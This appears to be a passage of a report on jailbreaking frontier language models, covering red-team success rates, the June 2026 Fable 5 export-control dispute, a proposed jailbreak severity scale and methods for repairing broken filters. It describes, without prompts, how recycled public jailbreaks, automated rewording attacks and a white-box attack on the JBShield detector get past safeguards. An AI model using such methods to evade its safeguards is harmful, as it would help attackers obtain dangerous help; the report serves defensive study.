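Testing a model with recycled public attacks works well as a minimum check. If the model fails against attacks that its competitors withstand, this shows that its safeguards are weak, even without considering adaptive attackers.

### An open model that refused everything

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with public weights, in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API.

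| Access the attack needed | Time spent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message only | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Also the standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Also the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The extra access and time made no difference, because the simplest attack already worked on everything. Somebody had posted that attack on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Fixed lists of known attacks are good at catching this kind of failure, so a developer could have found it by replaying one.

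The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the high success rates don't come from counting useless answers.

DeepSeek could block the attack on its own servers by adding a filter, but it can't change the copies that other people have downloaded, so the attack will keep working on those. The 15-minute attack matters most for people who can paste in a prompt but lack the skill to retrain a copy.

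The model refused every direct request, but its refusals broke down under attack, which also shows that refusal tests can mislead. A company that reported only the results for direct requests could truthfully have claimed a 100% refusal rate.

### The newest models

Gray Swan publishes results within days or weeks of a model's release. For chemical and biological weapons, it estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. These are its figures, in percent, for three models from November 2026:

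| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with biological weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who repeats similar attempts would probably need more tries, because these percentages are averages over many different attacks and requests. Each success also yields only one harmful answer, and a weapons project needs many.

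Gray Swan tests new models with attacks from its public contests. People developed those attacks against other models, so someone who spent a week on the new model might find better ones.

The contests let people adapt their attacks. From 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing which model they were attacking. About 2.8% of the messages broke the model. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

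Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, but together they recorded 157,308 breaks, an average of about 133 each. Some were probably more skilled and others more persistent, and many may have reused an attack once they had found it. The 2.8% figure therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the most successful ones.

Gray Swan's percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollars or AISI's hours, because each tester uses different requests, attackers and definitions of success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, identifies this as a general problem in biology, where there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

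### An automated campaign against Claude

The leaderboard result for Claude Fable 5 seems to conflict with a larger study of Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an attack program on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware. An open model with its refusal training removed wrote the attacks using free software from Franco's laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and no human expert took part.

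An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, up to three rounds | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| One rewording, with no feedback | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |

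Franco concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." The program got 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5, with at least one in every category.

"Sustained" overstates a search of only three rounds. About half of the adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round, and each later round added fewer than the one before. "Reliably" is accurate only in the sense that a program working through thousands of requests can count on getting some harmful answers. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request can't count on getting it, since the adaptive search failed on about 95% of requests to Fable 5.

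Franco also argues that, with millions of conversations a day, a success rate of this size would produce a steady stream of harmful output. The rate applies only to attacks, so the amount of harmful output depends on how many there are, and the study has no data on how many people attack Claude. At a 5% success rate, 100 attacks like these a day would produce five harmful answers, and 100,000 would produce 5,000.

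Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, but it faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, so Franco trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts in the adaptive search and rewording tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. That suggests Fable 5 was no harder to mislead once it had started to answer. However, all of these requests were harmful, so Fable 5 deserves credit for not answering.

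### How both findings can hold

FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that unlocks at least 75% of the requests in a dangerous area. Franco counted every harmful answer. Both tested Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while Franco's adaptive search got 667 harmful answers. These results are compatible because a model can give hundreds of harmful answers without failing consistently enough to meet FAR.AI's definition. Even on phishing and ransomware, the narrow subject where Opus 4.8 did worst, only 26.7% of Franco's attempts succeeded.

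The two studies also used different attacks. FAR.AI used only fixed ones. Like FAR.AI's, Franco's fixed attacks almost never succeeded, with 17 successes in 46,956 attempts against Fable 5. Nearly all of Franco's successes came from attacks in which a model rewrote each request.

Finally, the two studies' subjects barely overlap. FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber misuse, where developers have concentrated their classifiers, while most of Franco's requests concerned other harms. On cyber misuse, which both studies tested, Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Fable 5, and the single rewording never did. On misinformation, the two attacks together succeeded 21.7% of the time. AISI found a similar gap between biology and other subjects.

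Neither study covers the most worrying case, an adaptive attacker seeking a universal jailbreak to get weapons help from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest evidence comes from AISI, whose specialists have broken every system they tested, so it would be surprising if these two were unbreakable. It is unclear how many hours or dollars breaking them would take. FAR.AI's search ended at $14,200, but it used fixed attacks, so that figure does not show what an adaptive attacker would need to spend.

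## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to the damage it can do. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had a dispute over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and they had no common scale for judging how serious it was.

### The June 2026 dispute

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released the model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be subject to export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. An administration official gave this account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order took effect immediately and covered every foreign national, inside or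 outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

The government was responding to Amazon's report of the vulnerabilities and the one exploit that its researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary on the affair, describes the government's national security concern that the wrong people might jailbreak a leading model to get help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that before the controls came in, Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

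Anthropic published its own account on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. The company says it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a replacement classifier during that time. The account does not mention a refusal.

Anthropic also tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much weaker. If that is right, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 did little to deny them this particular ability.

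These tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a few outputs are only a sample of what it might unlock. The weaker models might not have matched Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but does not explain in its post how it looked for them. It also does not explain how much it told the other models, which matters because confirming a flaw someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

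Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the center's view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could still have a serious vulnerability.

The end of the controls doesn't show who was right, because the government may have concluded either that the new classifier had removed a real danger or that the danger had been small from the start.

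### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it expects to keep receiving reports of new ones. It sorts the jailbreaks into three groups by what they unlock.

A jailbreak is minor if the request it gets past the classifier is within the safety margin and very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic also counts a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks work that might be either harmful or defensive, but not the core behaviour the classifier exists to block. For example, a reader who gets the library's chatbot to reveal the butler's alibi, which the filter blocks only as a precaution, has found a minor jailbreak.

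A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because each one lets the attacker do only one thing.

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to the company, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30, and Amazon's jailbreak was minor.

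The grouping helps in interpreting public claims of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber mentions that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5. Even if he did, the claim alone doesn't show whether he got the model to answer a harmless request that is blocked as a safety margin or to produce a working attack.

However, the groups combine how harmful a behaviour is with how many behaviours the jailbreak unlocks, and a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. A jailbreak that produced only one working exploit, for software on most banks' servers, could do more damage than one that unlocked every way of defacing a website. The groups also leave out whether criminals can obtain the technique. Anthropic therefore proposed a more detailed rating.

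### Four axes and five levels

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an early draft that Anthropic wrote with feedback from partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. These partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the scale's publication on July 3. Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists have used for nearly two decades to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

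Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
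| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to reproduce, and then yields exploits that few human specialists could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

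The quality of the output also matters. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones, so the capability gain is lower. Considering quality avoids the mistake that Souly and colleagues found in published tests, which counted vague or useless answers as successes. The accuracy losses that Zhu and colleagues measured in jailbroken models would also lower the score.

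Ease of weaponization covers only the work that remains once the attacker has the recipe, while the difficulty of obtaining the recipe falls under discoverability. The attack that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, would get the highest score for discoverability because somebody had posted it on social media.

The rating then goes in this order:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "Informational".
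2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores. The total gives a provisional level.
3. Decide whether the total understates the real danger. The rater may raise the level for this reason but may never lower it.

The levels above zero are Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a Critical jailbreak is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a Low one.

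Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's level. The first is that the output is dangerous enough to warrant a response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, such as the exploit for banks' servers. The second is that the developer can't block the jailbreak soon because it exploits something fundamental about the model. The third is that the jailbreak becomes much worse when an attacker combines it with others that the developer hasn't blocked yet.

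The level is supposed to determine how fast the developer responds. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has not proposed a level at which a government should step in, so the two sides in June could have used the scale to describe severity in the same terms, but not to settle whether export controls were justified.

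### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. It was in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of other programs use to record what they do.

In the example, somebody jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two of the three versions take place in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. In those versions, the jailbreak gives the attacker something new and dangerous, so it gets a more severe rating.

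The score for breadth depends on what else the technique can do. If it finds only Log4Shell, it scores 0 for breadth, which lowers the total. But Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-discover critical vulnerability in widely used software as one reason to raise the level. Log4Shell fit that description in 2021, so a rater could raise the level even if the technique found nothing else.

In the third version, set today, the model gives the same answer, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other axes are not counted. The rating would be the same even if the technique were posted on every forum and worked on the first try.

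Amazon's jailbreak can be scored the same way. If Anthropic's tests are right and the technique unlocked only what weaker models could already do, its capability gain is zero or close to it. A zero would end the scoring, no matter how many tasks the technique worked on. The rating would then depend entirely on one comparison with other models, which the developer itself carried out.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

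In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own rating system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, Ferreira (2026) described it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the basic idea seems to have support outside the company.

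A common scale would also help the Forum's member companies share information about jailbreaks. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including jailbreaks. A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond. A rating would make that decision easier if the sender and the recipient apply the scale in the same way.

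### Developers rating their own failures

A developer has reasons to give jailbreaks of its own models low ratings. A high rating can alarm customers, require staff to work through the night and, since June, involve the government. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies being rated will face the same doubts as software vendors' scores for their own vulnerabilities.

In the essay *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and a co-author complain that when FAR.AI reports its findings to developers, the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so other researchers probably have less influence. According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route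 for reporting a jailbreak.

The rule against lowering a rating prevents a developer from scoring a jailbreak as High and then calling it Medium. But the rule applies only after scoring, so a developer that wants a low rating can still get one by choosing low scores on the axes. Capability gain leaves the most room for this because a zero on that axis ends the process.

Ratings also affect which jailbreaks outsiders learn about. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. If the company decides which jailbreaks are significant, a mistaken rating could keep the government from learning about one it would have wanted to examine.

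Scoring discoverability gives people who report jailbreaks an incentive to publish them, which developers should not want to encourage. A technique scores 0 on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the maximum score once it is public. A researcher who thinks a developer has wrongly dismissed a report could therefore raise the technique's rating by publishing it.

There are still good reasons to involve the developer. It can quickly reproduce the jailbreak and test the technique on other tasks. It can also search its records for signs that anyone has used the jailbreak, which outsiders can't easily do. Outside researchers also have a stake in the rating, because they get more attention, and sometimes more money, for a serious jailbreak than for a minor one.

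It would be sensible for the developer to propose a rating and for someone independent to check it. In cybersecurity, capability gain is well suited to independent checking because anyone with the report and access to the comparison models can try to reproduce the vulnerabilities, and a program can test whether an exploit works. The checker would need to see the jailbreak, so it would probably have to be a government institute or a trusted testing group. Anthropic has offered to give the government more access to its models and safeguards for testing, but most of the offer covers testing before release, and it does not give anyone the power to overrule a rating.

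Resilient Cyber would rather take the scale itself out of the companies' hands and give it to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers. OWASP is already working on an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers more than jailbreaks, including attackers who tamper with a model's training data. The author discloses that he is a founding member of the scoring project, so he isn't a neutral judge of where the work should go. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division are also founding members. They would still have a say under OWASP, but they would share it with government agencies, banks and universities.

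### A baseline that keeps moving

A rating is used to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, so it makes sense to measure the jailbreak against the tools available today. Blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere does little to stop them, and it takes the same help away from people defending their own systems. By this reasoning, a developer's work to stop its model from finding Log4Shell would be wasted.

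Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help attackers can already get is a problem, because earlier models raise that baseline. Suppose each new model can give attackers 10% more help than the last, and somebody jailbreaks each one. Each jailbreak looks minor because it adds only 10% to what the previous model offered. After ten models, attackers have about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as much help as they started with, although no jailbreak received a high rating.

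If raters count jailbroken models among the tools an attacker already has, weak safeguards on one model would also lower the ratings of jailbreaks on others. Jailbreaking a better-protected model would gain the attacker little unless that model is also more capable. FAR.AI could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro into helping with cyber misuse for a few hundred dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The security of the leading models as a group therefore depends heavily on the weakest.

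If an easy jailbreak of one model already gives criminals an ability, a second jailbreak with the same result adds little, so it is hard to call the second one's lower rating a flaw in the scale. But a rating of a single jailbreak can't be used to judge whether the overall level of danger is acceptable. That also requires a comparison with a fixed date, such as how much more attackers can do now than before anyone released these models. A rating could give both the danger added by the jailbreak and the total change since that date without much extra work.

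Because the baseline moves, a developer could get a lower severity rating by assessing a report late. The rule against lowering a rating applies only within a single assessment, and the Log4Shell example shows that a later assessment of the same output can give a lower level. Models improve so fast that a few months may be enough. Raters could avoid this by measuring the capability gain against the baseline on the day the report arrived, even if they score it later.

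A jailbreak's rating also depends on what its output is compared with. In its longer explanation, Anthropic includes scanners, public exploit frameworks and similar "publicly deployed resources" in the baseline. A novice may not know that such tools exist or how to run them. Anthropic gives its top score to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks. But a jailbreak that let thousands of novices do what any expert can already do might also cause a great deal of harm, and a rater who compared its output only with the best public tools could score it zero.

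### Whether the scores can be added

Adding the four scores assumes that a point on one axis is worth as much as a point on any other. There is a mathematical case for it. The harm a jailbreak causes plausibly depends on several factors that multiply: how much damage one successful attack does, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how many of the people who know the technique can make it work, and how many people know it. If every point on every axis multiplies the harm by the same number k, then

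harm = c × k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability),

where c is a constant. Only the total matters in this formula, so adding the scores is the right way to combine them. It also fits Anthropic's description of the levels as exponential, since each extra point multiplies the harm.

The formula helps explain why zero capability gain has a separate rule. A score of zero in the exponent multiplies the harm by 1, so without the rule, a broad, easy and public jailbreak would get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new and therefore did no extra harm.

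Nobody has shown that the points are equal, however. Suppose that each axis runs from 0 to 4 and that two jailbreaks get these scores:

| | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

A gives skilled attackers expert-level help but is hard to find and use. B is a well-known trick that gives a little help to anyone. They have the same total, so they start at the same level. If each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by 10, while a point on any other axis only doubles it, A causes 10⁴ × 2⁴ = 160,000 units of harm and B causes 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280, so A is 125 times as bad. If the multiples were swapped, B would be far worse.

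A rater's judgement can correct half of this error. A rater who noticed that A was much more dangerous than its total implied could raise its level, but could not lower B's. A scale that errs only upwards is reasonable when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, but too many high ratings would lead a developer's staff and governments to take high ratings less seriously.

CVSS was once an example of why such totals should not be treated as measurements, but its designers have since changed how they produce the scores. According to the version 4.0 user guide, which CISO2CISO (2023) reposted, the designers sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the groups, and the designers used these comparisons to rank all the groups from least to most severe. They then asked experts where to draw the lines between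 levels such as High and Critical, and spread the groups in each level across that level's range of scores, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for Critical.

A CVSS score of 9 therefore shows roughly where experts would rank a flaw relative to others, not that it is three times as bad as a flaw that scores 3. Jailbreak raters could use the same method with little work. Four axes with five possible scores each give only 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and experts could compare a sample of these in a few days. Their ranking would still be opinion, but it would show whether they agree that A and B belong at the same level, as raters assume when they simply add the scores.

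### What happened with software vulnerabilities

Two decades of experience with CVSS suggests that the bigger risk is using a severity score alone to decide what to fix first. Organisations have far more vulnerabilities than they can fix, and many organisations started with the highest scores. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery which found that using CVSS severity alone to measure risk was equivalent to choosing vulnerabilities at random. The score measures how bad an attack could be, but attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, and some are on machines that outsiders can't reach.

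Security specialists responded by adding other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses data on real attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same amount of risk as it would by following CVSS, with an eighth of the repair work. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since told federal agencies to stop setting repair deadlines by CVSS and to use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization instead, a method that leads to a decision about what to do and when.

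Anthropic's scale is better than a pure severity score in this respect, because ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. But both are a rater's estimates, and neither records whether anyone is using the jailbreak. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can often find out, because every attempt passes through its systems. Once it knows what a jailbreak looks like, it can search for other accounts that have tried it. Jailbreak ratings should include this evidence, which is more complete than what software vendors usually have about attacks on their customers.

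Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the four axes leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak that does little harm on a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous on a model that can change a company's live computer systems without human approval. The developer can't account for this in a single rating because it doesn't know what each customer has connected to the model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Most organisations have skipped the similar adjustments that CVSS allows, and Resilient Cyber expects most to skip these too.

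The comparison with software has limits. When somebody finds a flaw in a program like Log4j, thousands of organisations each have to install the repair, and each needs a way to decide what to fix first. A developer that hosts its own model can protect every customer by updating a classifier once. It may have only a handful of serious jailbreaks to rank at any time, so a crude scale could be good enough. Models with public weights are closer to the worst case in software, since the developer can't repair copies already downloaded, and a Critical rating would serve mainly as a warning to everyone else.

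## Strengthening a safeguard that has been broken

A developer can block a reported jailbreak almost at once by refusing any message that contains the exact prompt. The attacker then changes a few words and gets through again. A lasting repair has to stop the whole family of attacks the prompt belongs to, without blocking many of the harmless requests that resemble them.

### The steps of a repair

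Suppose a reader reports that the library's chatbot won't say who killed the colonel but did tell him who stood trial. The staff first reproduce the failure by asking the question about the trial ten times, because a model's answers vary. The chatbot names the niece in seven of its answers.

Next the staff work out what kind of failure it is. If the written rules don't cover the trial, they have to change the rules. If the rules cover it but the filter scored the answer as harmless, they have to retrain the filter. The fault may also be in the surrounding software, which retraining would not fix. In Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, a software error let users see text after the classifier had flagged it.

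Here the filter was at fault. The staff write variations that ask, for example, who went to prison or whom the jury convicted. They pair these with harmless questions about the length of the trial or the name of the judge, because otherwise the filter might learn to block every mention of a courtroom. They set some of the new questions aside and train the filter on the rest, together with its old examples. Before releasing the filter, they test it on the questions they set aside, the attacks it stopped before and a sample of ordinary questions.

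If the new filter stops the variations the staff set aside, rather than just the reader's own wording, they have blocked a class of questions, those that reveal the culprit through the trial, instead of a single attack. A question that reveals her through the colonel's will might still work.

A repair like this can't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded, such as those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

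### Repairing from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a largely automatic repair works when the developer has seen very few attacks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to write variations on each example, keeping its style but asking for different harmful things. The researchers fine-tuned an input filter on these variations and on ordinary chats. They used the filter to guard GPT-4o and two small open models, and newer models have since replaced all three.

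On average, the repair cut the success rate of the known attacks by 99.6%, a factor of more than 240. The team had also prepared a modified version of each attack, which the defender never saw. The repair cut the success rate of these versions by 93.6%, a factor of more than 15.

The generated variations accounted for much of the drop in successful attacks. When the team instead repeated the one example in the training data, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across the known and modified versions. With all 1,000 attempts at variations, the rate was about 1.3%.

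Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to match. With one example of each attack to work from, this filter cut the success rate of known attacks more than 15-fold, but it worked much less well against the modified versions. Matching text is close to patching a single attack, whereas the fine-tuned filter seems to have learned something about the class of attacks.

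The fine-tuned filter blocked only slightly more harmless chats than before, probably partly because it had never trained on chats of this kind, so the new training also made it better at recognising ordinary ones. A filter already well trained on its users' traffic wouldn't get that benefit.

The modified attacks were a limited test, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody looked for new weak points in the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may design attacks around it. The method also requires the developer to notice a jailbreak soon after someone uses it. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, the repair comes too late. The method is more useful against projects that need a long series of answers, because the developer may be able to cut off the attacker partway through.

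### Keeping a filter up to date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, and worked as well as having people label every prompt. The method worked because people mostly adapted old jailbreaks, so each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's attacks. A completely new attack defeats it, because the detector labels the attack harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. The study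 also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used on its commercial filter since April 2026. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a failure and collecting at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The current filter judges each example eight times, and the system keeps every one the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones. The system then trains a new filter from scratch on these examples and the data kept from earlier repairs.

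The system releases the new filter only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Scores run from 0 to 100, and both missed threats and false alarms lower them. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training text, and people took over.

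Ming and colleagues report the scores for six of the repairs, in the order the company made them. Three dealt with new ways of disguising a request and three with subjects the filter had not covered.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own repair | Just after | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
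| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The repairs lasted, but each removed only one class of failure and did little against threats that no repair had covered yet. After five repairs, the filter's score on the third disguise, which none of them covered, had risen by only 11 points. An extra round of training during the fifth repair raised the scores on all five covered threats but lowered the score on the third disguise from 73.2 to 68.7.

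The second disguise also shows why a repair needs harmless examples. The original filter caught 97% of the harmful requests written this way but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The repair cut false alarms to under 2%.

The test prompts came mostly from Sangfor's customers. The final filter also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of prompts that the team reproduced from published attacks, which makes it less likely that the filter relies only on patterns specific to those customers' prompts. None of these tests involved attackers adapting to the repaired filter.

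Some systems try to do without the human confirmation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains a filter when incoming requests look unlike its training data. In the comparison by Ming and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, this trigger never fired for either kind of misinformation because the requests looked like ordinary text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets weekly or monthly and selects them partly by popularity, so it would probably miss an attack that only a few criminals know about. Sangfor deliberately keeps the human check, partly to make it harder to feed the system bad examples.

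### Anthropic's replacement classifier

Anthropic replaced its classifier after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 led to export controls. The new classifier blocks the technique described in the report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for variations on the technique. In the rapid-response experiments, modified attacks got through about 16 times as often as known ones, so the 99% figure could greatly overstate the protection against an attacker who changes the method.

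When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that, in Anthropic's tests, found the same vulnerabilities. Unless that model's safeguards block the request, an attacker may get the same information from it. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the original failure was minor, but it also means the repair did little to keep that information from attackers.

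The repair caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. By September, Anthropic expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

### Rebuilding a detector after a break

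Sometimes new training examples won't help because a safeguard's weakness is in its design. JBShield, a research defence published in 2025, looks in a model's activations for one signal that a request is harmful and another that it is a jailbreak. It looks for each signal in a single layer of the model. It flags a prompt only when both signals are strong, so an attacker has to suppress only one. Its designers had reported that an attack adapted to it never succeeded against Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) gave the attacker the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence, and the attack succeeded on up to 53.4% of requests. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not fix it.

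Their replacement takes 15 measurements. They first find the model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, or the reverse. At three layers, and for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, they measure how closely the activations line up with this direction. They then calculate how far the list of measurements, f, is from the typical list for harmless prompts:

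d = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ].

μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary and which ones vary together. A gap of 0.3 therefore adds more to the distance in a measurement that rarely varies by more than 0.1 than in one that often varies by 0.5. The detector calculates the distance from typical harmful prompts in the same way, and flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold. Because it looks for prompts that resemble neither group, it needs no examples of jailbreaks, and it leaves plainly harmful requests for the model itself to refuse.

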